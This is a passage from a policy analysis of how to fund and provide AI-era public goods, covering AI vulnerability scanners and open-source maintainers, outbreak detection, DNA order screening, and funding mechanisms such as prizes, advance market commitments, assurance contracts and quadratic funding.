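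In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86% by DARPA's count, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The contest cost far more, with $29.5 million in prizes, but the finalists had to publish their systems, and four did so immediately. Other people can therefore use the systems without funding another contest, though they still have to pay for the commercial AI models that the systems need.

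The $152 doesn't include a maintainer's time. A repair can pass the organisers' tests and still break something that users depend on, so somebody who knows the program has to read it. Real projects also have no known answers to check the tools' results against. The contest showed that a funder can get useful tools by rewarding repairs and requiring publication, but it could not show how well volunteer maintainers would cope once such tools were widely used.

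### Early access for defenders

By 2026 the AI developers had much stronger tools of their own. A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so Anthropic and OpenAI decided to give selected defenders access first.

| | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Daybreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First users | 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations | Security and infrastructure companies, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Oracle |
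| Later users | About 150 more organisations from June 2026 | Priority for utilities, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers |
| Support offered | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations | $1 billion, mostly in subsidised access, over six months |
| Published results | 5,087 flaws reported to open-source projects and 629 patched by 2 November | Few, because many findings are still confidential |

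Anthropic chose new Project Glasswing partners whose failure would hurt many others. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners come from over 15 countries and include power, water and healthcare organisations. Each must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access.

Daybreak has several levels of access, with more checks for the more powerful tools. Its $1 billion programme starts in the United States. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that registering does not guarantee access to a model, funding or a particular date. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation* notes that confidentiality leaves outsiders little to review, so it is too early to say what the subsidy has achieved.

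Both tools are club goods, like paid access to any frontier model, but the patches an open-source project releases are public goods, which even people the developer turned away can install. Restricting access to the tools is reasonable here because opening them to everybody would also admit attackers. But the developer then decides whose software gets attention first. Choosing members by the number of people at risk favours large organisations and can overlook small projects like Log4j, which was built into other people's products. A government can also bar foreigners from access, as the American order of June 2026 did with Mythos 5.

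A public funder therefore has little reason to buy more access to the tool for companies that can afford it. It can do more by paying people to check and repair what the tool finds in free software. Anthropic's donations to open-source security groups came to $4 million, a twenty-fifth of its maximum in usage credits. (Credits at list price also cost the developer less than the same amount in cash.)

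### From finding flaws to fixing them

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of 97 patches, or 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%.

Those reports are a small part of what the models have produced. Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for them unchecked. That left about 28,000 possible flaws that nobody had reviewed or reported.

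Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's own staff could find a flaw, write the fix and ship it. Volunteers who receive a report from outside have to confirm the problem first, then find time to write and release a fix. Some have asked Anthropic to slow the pace of its reports.

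Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a harsher assessment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that he found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, and that 2,073 of its 7,349 entries were duplicates or had been withdrawn. Some of the difference between 217 and 629 may come from fixes whose details are still confidential. Anthropic's 94% could also include many duplicates, because it counts a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it. A funder should therefore count patches, preferably those that users have installed.

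Of the reported flaws, 4,458 remain unpatched. If each took an engineer one week at $150,000 a year, repairing them all would cost about $13 million, or about an eighth of the maximum that Anthropic set aside for usage credits. This estimate is rough, because many flaws will turn out to be duplicates or too trivial to fix, and others will take longer than a week. Engineers also need time to learn a program, however much they are paid, which is a reason to hire maintainers before the next wave of reports.

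### curl and the flood of reports

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and its maintainers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it full time since 2019, with a small team. In January 2026 he ended the project's cash rewards for reporting flaws, because the rewards were attracting worthless reports written with AI.

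By spring the reports had become good, which made them harder to deal with. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that more than one was arriving each day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024. He was spending nearly all his time on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

A maintainer's attention is a common-pool resource. Anybody can send in a report, and each one takes time that the maintainer can't spend on another. AI has made reports easy to write without making them equally easy to check. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, said its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained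 that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

Stenberg's responses resemble the rules that Ostrom found in long-lived commons. He closed the queue for all of July. He asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, and to supply code that demonstrates it and a suggested fix. Since 26 October the project has handled minor flaws in public, so that more people can help. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, but Stenberg accepts that because the team can't keep up otherwise.

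The July pause also informally tested whether companies would pay for support. curl kept supporting its paying customers throughout, so a company worried about the pause could have bought a contract. Stenberg reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that none did, and concludes that companies weren't worried. They may also have expected the team to deal with anything serious for free, as it always had.

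In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, and following its advice would have created a flaw | 1 |

The reports were mostly accurate but overstated the danger. OpenAI's partner, the security firm Trail of Bits, had a similar result in June. After a week on curl, its engineer had listed 22 issues. The team had confirmed one of them as a security flaw by the time Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* described the work.

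The scanners merit funders' attention despite these low rates, because repairing one high-severity flaw in a program as common as curl may be worth more than repairing dozens of minor ones. In September Anthropic's scanner found a flaw in curl that the project's team rated as high severity, a level it had used only twice since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and released a repair on 14 October, two weeks before its next version was due.

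Whoever runs a scanner should do more of the work of sorting its results. OpenAI's Patch the Planet does some of this by pairing Trail of Bits' researchers with open-source projects, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* describes. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs, and companies launched at least five initiatives within about two months. A clearing house can save maintainers a great deal of time by removing duplicates before they arrive, but only if the other initiatives send their findings through it. Otherwise, a project such as curl could receive a separate report of the same flaw from each one.

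### Detecting outbreaks

Early detection of outbreaks is mostly a summed good, since each additional site that tests for new diseases makes an early warning more likely. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of catching a new outbreak in time, independently of the others. Ten sites would catch it 65% of the time, twenty 88%, and thirty 96%. The last ten add only 8 percentage points, so a funder with twenty sites at home may do better to pay for ten in a country that has none.

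Small improvements in sensitivity can give useful extra warning time. If infections double every four days, an alarm triggered when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease sounds about 13 days earlier than one triggered at one in 100 (4 × log₂10).

The main American system tests sewage, which picks up infections even in people who never see a doctor. In 2025 it cost about $125 million and covered roughly two-fifths of the population, or less than a dollar per person covered. That year the White House proposed cutting the budget to about $25 million. Most of the system's tests are for known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unfamiliar one, but it costs more and needs people who can interpret the results, so a funder might start at a few large airports and cities.

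Detecting an outbreak helps other countries only if the country that detects it tells them. A government that reports an outbreak risks travel bans and lost trade, much as a developer that reports an incident risks lawsuits. Funding for foreign detection sites should therefore come with an agreement to share results and a promise to help any country that reports an outbreak.

### Screening DNA orders

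Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the main industry group promise to do both, and the group estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity to make such DNA.

That 80% coverage works well against careless customers, who order from their usual supplier, but much less well against determined ones, who can look for a supplier that doesn't check. Screening is therefore close to a weakest-link good, and paying the careful suppliers to be more careful would do little.

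Suppliers can get screening software for free. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, screens orders free of charge and encrypts them so that it can't read a customer's designs. Another non-profit, IBBIS, gives away a program that suppliers can run themselves. Suppliers still have to pay staff to follow up the alerts. If a company takes 50,000 orders a year, half a per cent of them raise an alert, and each alert takes an hour of a $60-an-hour specialist's time, follow-up costs $15,000 a year, or 30 cents an order.

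The thirty-cent cost of screening is small, but a supplier that skips the checks saves the money, delivers faster and may win customers who dislike questions. Free screening software gives suppliers one less excuse, but those that skip the checks keep that advantage. Buyers can reduce it by refusing to use suppliers that don't screen. American rules from 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to do this. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to replace the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A foundation or ministry can put the same condition in its own grant agreements now. Reaching private buyers and the last few suppliers will take a law, preferably in every country where suppliers operate, and occasional test orders to check that suppliers comply.

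### Whether a defence helps defenders more

A funder can put four questions to anyone proposing a defence.

1. What could an attacker do with it that they can't do already?
2. Will defenders get it first, and for long enough to act?
3. Does the protection reach people automatically, or must each of them do something?
4. If it turns out to help attackers, can the provider withdraw it?

The third question is often decisive for software, because publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers know of five flaws in a program, and every user is exposed to all five. A scanning project repairs 40 flaws, including four of those five. If 95% of users install the repairs, the average user is exposed to 1 + 40 × 0.05 = 3 flaws that attackers know about, so the project has helped. If only 80% install them, the average is 1 + 40 × 0.2 = 9, and the project has made things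 worse for the time being. The break-even point is 90%.

The sum leaves out two later effects that make scanning look better. More users will install the repairs over time, and attackers with their own AI tools would have found some of the other 36 flaws anyway. But installation can be slow even in rich companies. TechTarget quotes a Red Hat executive's estimate that the 500 largest American firms take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. A scanning project should therefore budget for automatic updates and for help for users who are slow to install repairs, and agree with maintainers on a pace of reporting they can keep up with.

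Paying for code maintenance passes the test easily, since an attacker gains little from better-maintained code. Testing sewage for disease also passes easily. DNA screening passes as long as the provider controls access to the detailed list of what it screens for. A powerful model for finding software flaws passes only while access is restricted and repairs keep pace with the flaws it finds. Its developer should have to show that both conditions are met before widening access.

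## Paying for the goods with tools that already exist

Someone still has to pay for a defence that passes this test, and for shared tests, datasets and research. Funders already have several tools for doing so, which differ mainly in when funders pay and who loses money if the work fails.

### Grants and focused research organisations

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Economists call this push funding, while pull funding pays only for results. Grants suit research whose output nobody can describe in advance, which is why the Alignment Project uses them. They also suit people who can't afford to wait for payment, such as a university team or a volunteer maintainer. Their weakness is that applicants usually know more about their own chances than the funder does. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, see pull funding as a way to reduce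 this problem, but as a supplement to grants rather than a replacement.

A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit that takes on a project too big for one university group and too unprofitable for a company. It hires a full-time team, typically for about five years, to build one tool or dataset, and the staff don't have to produce papers or sales. Convergent Research, an American non-profit, has started several since 2021. One develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which AI companies now use to train systems that do mathematics. But Lean was about ten years old when that organisation took it over in 2023, so it is weak evidence that the approach works for something new.

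A shared testing platform would fit this approach well, but it would still need upkeep in year six, after the team had gone. A funder should settle by about year three who will maintain it, while the people who built it are still there to hand it over.

### Prizes

A prize moves the risk of failure from the funder to the contestants. Suppose five teams could each attempt a problem at a cost of $1 million, with an independent 20% chance of success. Grants to all five would cost $5 million and produce a solution 67% of the time. If the funder instead offered a prize to one successful team, each team would have about a 13.4% chance of winning, so the prize would have to be at least $7.4 million to make entering worthwhile. The funder would pay it 67% of the time, so the average cost would be $5 million, the same as for grants. The prize would cost more if teams wanted extra pay for bearing the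 risk, and less if it kept out teams that knew their ideas were poor.

Contestants sometimes spend far more than the prize is worth. The Ansari X Prize paid $10 million in 2004 for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks, and the competing teams reportedly spent about $100 million in total. That looks like a bargain for the sponsor, though the teams must have duplicated much of each other's work. A prize can also reward the wrong thing. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, then never used the full winning system because the gain in accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

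Prizes therefore suit best-shot goods when there is a clear test of success and winners must publish their work, as in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. They are a poor way to fund maintenance, because it has no end point.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a stated price if it meets a stated standard. It deals with the hold-up problem, in which customers can bargain the price down to little more than the running costs once a firm has built its factory. A firm that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. A binding promise made beforehand gives it a reason to invest.

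The best-known trial of this approach was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Firms could compete for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The donors expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised X million doses a year would receive X/200 of the $1.5 billion as a top-up on its early sales.

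In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. With a top-up of $3.50 a dose, that covered about 64 million of the 300 million doses each firm would deliver over ten years. Linking the money to promised capacity was important because, if the donors had topped up every sale until the fund ran out, a single firm with a small factory could eventually have collected all of it.

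By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine, and together they received more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. People disagree about how much of this would have happened without the advance commitment. The three economists, who helped design the scheme, concede that they have no valid counterfactual. They make a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which poor countries received over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. A comparison with one other vaccine can't rule out other causes, and *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the paper, identified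 checks on the estimates as an obvious next step.

MSF, the medical charity, criticizes the scheme in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). It points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so poor countries needed an affordable price rather than a new invention. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund. Both expanded only as far as their contracts required, and shortages from 2012 to 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF does accept that the scheme increased supply.

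The final evaluation by Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, supports parts of both accounts. It found little price competition and no evidence that the money had sped up research on new vaccines. It also found that firms had expanded production because they were more confident of selling the doses, and that coverage was probably higher than for other vaccines. According to the evaluation, though, demand might have been high without the commitment.

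Kremer and colleagues reasonably reply to critics of the price that overpaying wastes some money, but offering too little may mean that children get no vaccine at all. On their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse the lower price. But they acknowledge that both firms kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less at the start.

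The scheme was therefore better at getting factories built than at getting vaccines invented, which limits its use for AI. Copies of a published test or a software library are free, so no factory is needed. Advance commitments suit services where each extra unit costs money, such as security reviews of open-source software. A ministry could promise $40,000 towards each of the first 250 reviews that met its standard, up to $10 million in total, if the software's users paid another $5,000 per review. Kremer and colleagues recommend such co-payments for products that are still far off, to check that somebody wants them. They also expect firms to lobby for specifications that suit their own products, so the ministry shouldn't let the likely suppliers write the standard.

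### Assurance contracts

People who would benefit from a good may be willing to pay for it, but only if others pay too. In an assurance contract, each person pledges money, and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a target. Kickstarter works this way. The contract protects people from paying for a project that falls short of its target, but if everyone expects it to fall short, nobody has a reason to bother pledging.

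In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed paying a bonus to everyone who has pledged to fund a public good if the funding target isn't met. His *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents the idea as a challenge to Samuelson's conclusion that no decentralised scheme could find the best amount of a public good.

Suppose ten laboratories would each gain $1.5 million from a shared set of tests that costs $10 million. The organiser asks each for $1 million and needs all ten pledges. If the round fails, each laboratory that pledged pays nothing and receives $50,000. The first two rows of the table show what one laboratory gains under this rule. The other three rows show its gains if the tests cost only $8 million, so eight pledges are enough, and every laboratory that pledged still pays its $1 million.

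| Pledges needed | Other laboratories pledging | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten | Nine | $500,000 | $0 |
| Ten | Eight or fewer | $50,000 | $0 |
| Eight | Seven | $500,000 | $0 |
| Eight | Six or fewer | $50,000 | $0 |
| Eight | Eight or nine | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

When the organiser needs all ten, pledging is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, all ten pledge, the organiser builds the tests and nobody collects a bonus. The most the organiser could have to pay is $450,000, if nine pledged and one refused.

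When eight pledges are enough, the result no longer holds because of the last row. A laboratory that expects eight others to pledge will refuse, because it gets the tests anyway and saves $1 million. Every laboratory would like to be one of the two that stay out. If they can't agree on which two, one stable outcome is for each to pledge with the same probability, about 67%, at which pledging and refusing pay equally well on average. The round then succeeds about 31% of the time. Without the bonus, the figures are 63% and 22%, and it is also stable for nobody to pledge. The bonus therefore still makes success more likely, but no longer guarantees it.

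An experiment on this harder case gave similar results. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarises a study by Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in which several owners had to agree to sell for a deal to go ahead, and could earn more by holding out. In the second half of the sessions, the bonus raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled the rate of success. The participants were selling assets rather than giving to a public good, so the figures may not carry over exactly.

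The same three economists had already tested gifts in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021). Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth about 600 to them in total. They succeeded 43.5% of the time when they were promised an ordinary refund if the project failed. Adding a 20% bonus to the refund on all pledges raised this to 60.5%, and offering the bonus only on pledges made in the first minute raised it to 67.0%. The difference between the two bonus schemes could easily be chance. About a third of the projects still failed with the early bonus, although every one was worth more than it cost.

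Trials outside the laboratory have been tiny. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* had found four by 2023. One raised $300 for a charity from 20 people. In another, the writer Arjun Panickssery offered to review a book if ten people paid him, got nine, and lost $45 in bonuses. A plan for house dinners also failed, as did a play-money appeal for a new website feature, which the site's owners built anyway. In a fifth trial, the paper's author successfully raised $629 towards a website for such contracts. Organisers can misjudge what people will pay or fail to reach potential backers, and an offer to pay backers if a project fails can look like a scam. *Signaling Quality* gives a reason for backers to see the offer as a sign of a strong project instead, because an organiser with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonus.

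Assurance contracts fit weakest-link goods well because every contribution is necessary. Five laboratories could each promise to meet a security standard on condition that the other four did. For a summed good that can go ahead with eight contributors out of ten, the organiser could encourage pledges by giving pledgers the results before everyone else. But in the example, a laboratory would refuse to pledge unless getting the results late would cost it at least $1 million of the $1.5 million it stood to gain, so a short delay won't be enough.

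### Quadratic funding

An assurance contract needs a known group and a fixed target. A funder with hundreds of small projects to choose from can let their users guide the money instead. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way of doing this in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). People give to the projects they like, and a sponsor tops up each project to a total of

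G = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

where g₁ to gₙ are the separate gifts. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project receives $10,000. The gifts supply $100 of that and the sponsor supplies $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, the total is $100 and the sponsor adds nothing. The formula rewards broad support over large gifts.

The square roots also lead to Samuelson's condition. When somebody who has given gᵢ adds a dollar, G rises by √G/√gᵢ dollars. That person keeps giving until the extra benefit just repays the dollar, so that MBᵢ × √G/√gᵢ = 1, or MBᵢ = √gᵢ/√G. Adding this up over all the givers gives

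MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)/√G = 1

and 1 is what another dollar's worth of the good costs.

In the earlier model, five laboratories deciding separately supply $2 million of testing when the best total is $10 million. Under quadratic funding, each would give $400,000, and the formula would raise the total to the best level, (5 × √0.4)² = $10 million. The laboratories would still give only $2 million between them, and the sponsor would have to find the other $8 million. A sponsor can use quadratic funding to decide where to put its money, but the method doesn't get the beneficiaries to pay more.

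The derivation also assumes that every giver is a real person acting alone. Someone with $100 and 100 fake accounts can send $1 from each and collect the $9,900 match. A fixed pool limits the sponsor's loss, but the fake accounts then take money from honest projects. If two projects, each with 100 real supporters, share a pool of $9,900, they get $4,950 apiece. A third project with 100 fake supporters reduces that to $3,300.

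Real people can cheat as well. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes two project owners who back each other. If each has $100 and splits it evenly between the two projects, each project receives (2 × √50)², or $200, and both owners have doubled their money. If one doesn't return the favour, the other loses $50, but owners who meet again in every round have good reason to cooperate. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl recommended identity checks, audits of small groups that draw large matches, and heavy fines. They regarded collusion as perhaps the greatest difficulty, because a sponsor wants a project's supporters to form a community, and people in a community can easily make deals.

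Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used the method since soon after its invention. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Gitcoin admits only projects that its organisers have checked, and a typical round has a pool of $50,000 to $200,000. Users prove their identity by linking social media accounts and paying a small amount. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) notes that this makes fake accounts harder to run but leaves the risk of collusion. Gitcoin's rounds are good evidence that the method can work with small sums, but they don't test whether users choose better projects than an expert panel would.

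A cautious ministry could use quadratic funding for a small part of its software maintenance budget, and match donations only from organisations that can prove they use the software. Quadratic funding would be a poor way to choose alignment research, because few people can judge it.

### Credits, purchases and conditions on subsidies

AI and cloud companies often give computing credits instead of money. A funder should value these credits at what the recipient would otherwise have spent on computing. If a team receives credits with a list price of $100,000 but would have bought only $30,000 of computing, the gift frees $30,000 of its budget. The other $70,000 in credits buys computing that the team wanted less, and it can't pay a maintainer's salary. Credits are also awkward when the team tests the donor's models, because the donor could punish bad results. A neutral body that pooled credits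 from several developers and chose the recipients itself would make this harder.

A ministry that needs something for its own use can buy it and pay extra for the right to publish it. Suppose a supplier wants $500,000 for a test of medical chatbots, or $600,000 if the ministry may publish it. If four other health ministries would each value the test at $50,000, the extra $100,000 buys them $200,000 of value. Public orders can also build up an industry. American missile and space programmes bought nearly all the early integrated circuits, and the average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to about $2 in 1968. But procurement is unsuitable for open-ended research, because the ministry has to know what it wants.

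Governments can also attach conditions to subsidies they already plan to pay. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests asking companies that benefit from public computing, energy or research money to provide things like researcher access, safety testing, open technical standards and cheap computing for universities. Conditions are most valuable for things a company doesn't normally sell, such as access to the inside of a closed model.

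Conditions attached to subsidies aren't free. If a company would build a data centre for a subsidy of $80 million, and the state pays $100 million in return for computing time worth $20 million, the extra $20 million is the full price of that time. The state gains from the condition only if it would have paid the $100 million without it.

B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, told Mother Jones that a fifth of a data centre's capacity should go to public goods. A planned European gigafactory would have 100,000 processors, so a fifth would be 20,000, nearly three times as many as IndiaAI's users were running in the official breakdown. Even 1% would provide 8.8 million processor-hours a year. A government could start with 1% and increase the share if researchers used it all.

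The government should put its conditions in the contract before the company builds anything. Companies that expect a government to change the terms afterwards will probably ask for more money at the start. The American government changed the terms for Intel when it converted $11.1 billion of semiconductor subsidies into a stake of nearly 10% (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

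### When new money replaces old

In the extreme case of crowding out, donors reduce their giving by as much as the government puts in. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out when this happens.

Suppose two foundations have $10 million each, and each gives $3 million towards the same set of tests. The government then taxes each foundation $1 million and spends the $2 million on those tests. If each foundation cuts its gift to $2 million, the tests still receive $6 million and each foundation still has $7 million for everything else, so the government's spending has added no tests. Neither foundation has a reason to give a different amount, because both preferred this combination before the tax and the tax has not made a better one available.

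The result depends on several conditions, and a funder can look for cases in which they fail.

- The tax may be larger than the gift. If the government takes $4 million from each foundation, they can't reduce their gifts below zero, so the total rises to $8 million.
- Other people may pay the tax. Suppose each foundation likes to keep $7 for every $6 that the tests receive in total. If the $2 million comes from taxpayers who weren't giving, each foundation cuts its gift to $2.3 million, and the total rises to $6.6 million.
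- Donors may enjoy giving in itself, or want credit for it. They will then cut their gifts by less than the tax.
- The government may pay for something that the donors don't regard as a substitute, such as upkeep when they only fund new tests.

In the second case the donors still withdraw $1.4 million of the $2 million, so taxing new people only partly solves the problem. Real donors do seem to cut their giving substantially, though not by the full amount of the tax. In a laboratory experiment that James Andreoni published in 1993, gifts fell by about 70% of the amount taxed. Andreoni and Abigail Payne later found that much of the drop in gifts to real charities occurred because the charities did less fundraising after winning a government grant.

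A ministry can therefore reduce crowding out by requiring grantees to keep up their fundraising and by asking existing donors about their plans before it announces a budget. A matching grant also helps, because the project then loses a public dollar for every dollar a donor withdraws. A levy on AI developers needs particular care if some of them already pay for shared tests. A small levy may only replace those payments, but one larger than the payments would have to increase total funding.

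### Public stakes in AI companies

Most of these tools spend money that someone has already raised. In 2026 American politicians and companies discussed public ownership of part of the AI industry as a new source of money. In April OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the top AI companies hand over 50% of their stock, and President Trump said he would look into public stakes (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary, *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting 5% from each leading company (cited in Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

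A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, and a fund that paid out 3% of that each year would have $1.5 billion a year to spend. But little of it might go to public goods. Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund* describes a plan to pay dividends to citizens and support healthcare, education and housing. Kalash mentions public computing as one possible use. The money would also be irregular. AI companies may pay no dividends for years, in which case the fund would have to sell shares. Share prices would probably fall after a serious AI accident, just when the state needed money for repairs and research.

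The more serious problem is that a government would own part of the companies it regulates. Suppose a safety rule would protect the public but reduce the value of the $1 trillion company by a tenth. A fund with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion, but one with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion, and ministers who had promised dividends to voters would have a strong reason to drop the rule.

Kalash thinks a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between the roles. He would put the shares in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and limit or suspend the fund's voting rights. Companies would get no exemption from liability or competition law and no promise of rescue. Sanders's plan would instead give the public some influence over how the companies are run. That influence might help restrain a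 reckless company, but it would also make the state partly responsible for the company's decisions.

A small government stake without votes may create less of a conflict of interest than it seems. The American government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it has long had an interest in the success of companies it regulates. But the tax applies to new competitors as well as established companies. A fund that held shares only in today's leading companies would give the state a reason to protect them from newcomers.

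Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies like the idea because they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Cavello objects that relying on ownership means partly giving up on other forms of regulation. An agenda for the next few years shouldn't depend on this money. A levy on developers would raise funds sooner and without making the state a shareholder. If a fund is set up, the law creating it should reserve a fixed share of the payout for public goods, based on the fund's average value over several years so that grants don't rise and fall with the stock market.

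### Matching tools to goods

| Tool | Kind of good it suits | Example | Where it fits badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Best-shot research with an unpredictable result | A new alignment method | Work that a company would pay for anyway |
| Focused research organisation | One large public tool or dataset | A shared testing platform | Upkeep after the team has gone |
| Prize | Best-shot goods with a clear test of success | A tool that repairs software flaws | Maintenance, and teams without savings |
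| Advance market commitment | Services for which each extra unit costs money | Security reviews of free software | Anything that nobody can specify yet |
| Assurance contract | Weakest-link goods, and summed goods that need every contributor | A joint security standard | Goods that can go ahead without some beneficiaries |
| Quadratic funding | Many small summed goods that users can judge | Open-source packages | Specialist research, or users without verified identities |
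| Donated computing credits | A private input for short projects | A single round of tests | Salaries and long commitments |
| Procurement | Information goods that the buyer needs and can describe | A test of medical chatbots | Open-ended research |
| Conditions on subsidies | Private inputs and club goods that a company controls | Researchers' access to a closed model | Companies that don't need the subsidy |
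| Public stake or wealth fund | Long-term revenue for any of these goods | A fixed share of a fund's payout | Urgent needs, or a fund that the regulator controls |

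## Assigning providers and planning the first year

Even with a grant or a prize, somebody has to produce a public good and maintain it. The main candidates are governments, AI companies, philanthropies, international consortia and groups of users who run a resource themselves.

### Five kinds of provider

| Provider | Motive | Skill | Staying power | Accountable to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
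| Government | Public safety, growth and national advantage | Good at rules and purchasing, often short of AI engineers | Can pay for decades, but priorities change with ministers | Parliament, auditors and courts |
| AI company | Profit, reputation and fear of a disaster | The most skilled engineers, with full access to their own models | As long as the work suits the business | Shareholders, customers and regulators |
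| Philanthropy | The donor's mission | Good at finding people, seldom builds anything itself | A few years per grant | Its own board |
| International consortium | A shared cost and a say in the result | Can draw on several countries' experts | Slow to start, hard to close | Member governments |
| User-run commons | Members need the good for their own work | Knows what users want, often short of money and computers | Decades if members stay, months if one tired person does everything | Its members |

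Only a government can compel developers to cooperate, so it has to do the jobs that need every developer's cooperation, such as requiring reports of serious incidents. It is less well placed to write tests, because it competes with developers for staff. The departures from AISI's alignment team show how quickly a public body can lose the people who made a programme work.

Companies know their own models best but have the least reason to publish the models' flaws. Their charitable money is easier to accept, but it may not buy public goods. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, promises $50 million to 163 American non-profits, an average of about $307,000 each. Recipients can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products, but they are community services, arts groups and local newsrooms that want to explore AI. Little of the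 money is likely to produce a test or dataset that others can use, so a ministry shouldn't subtract it from its estimate of what still needs to be provided.

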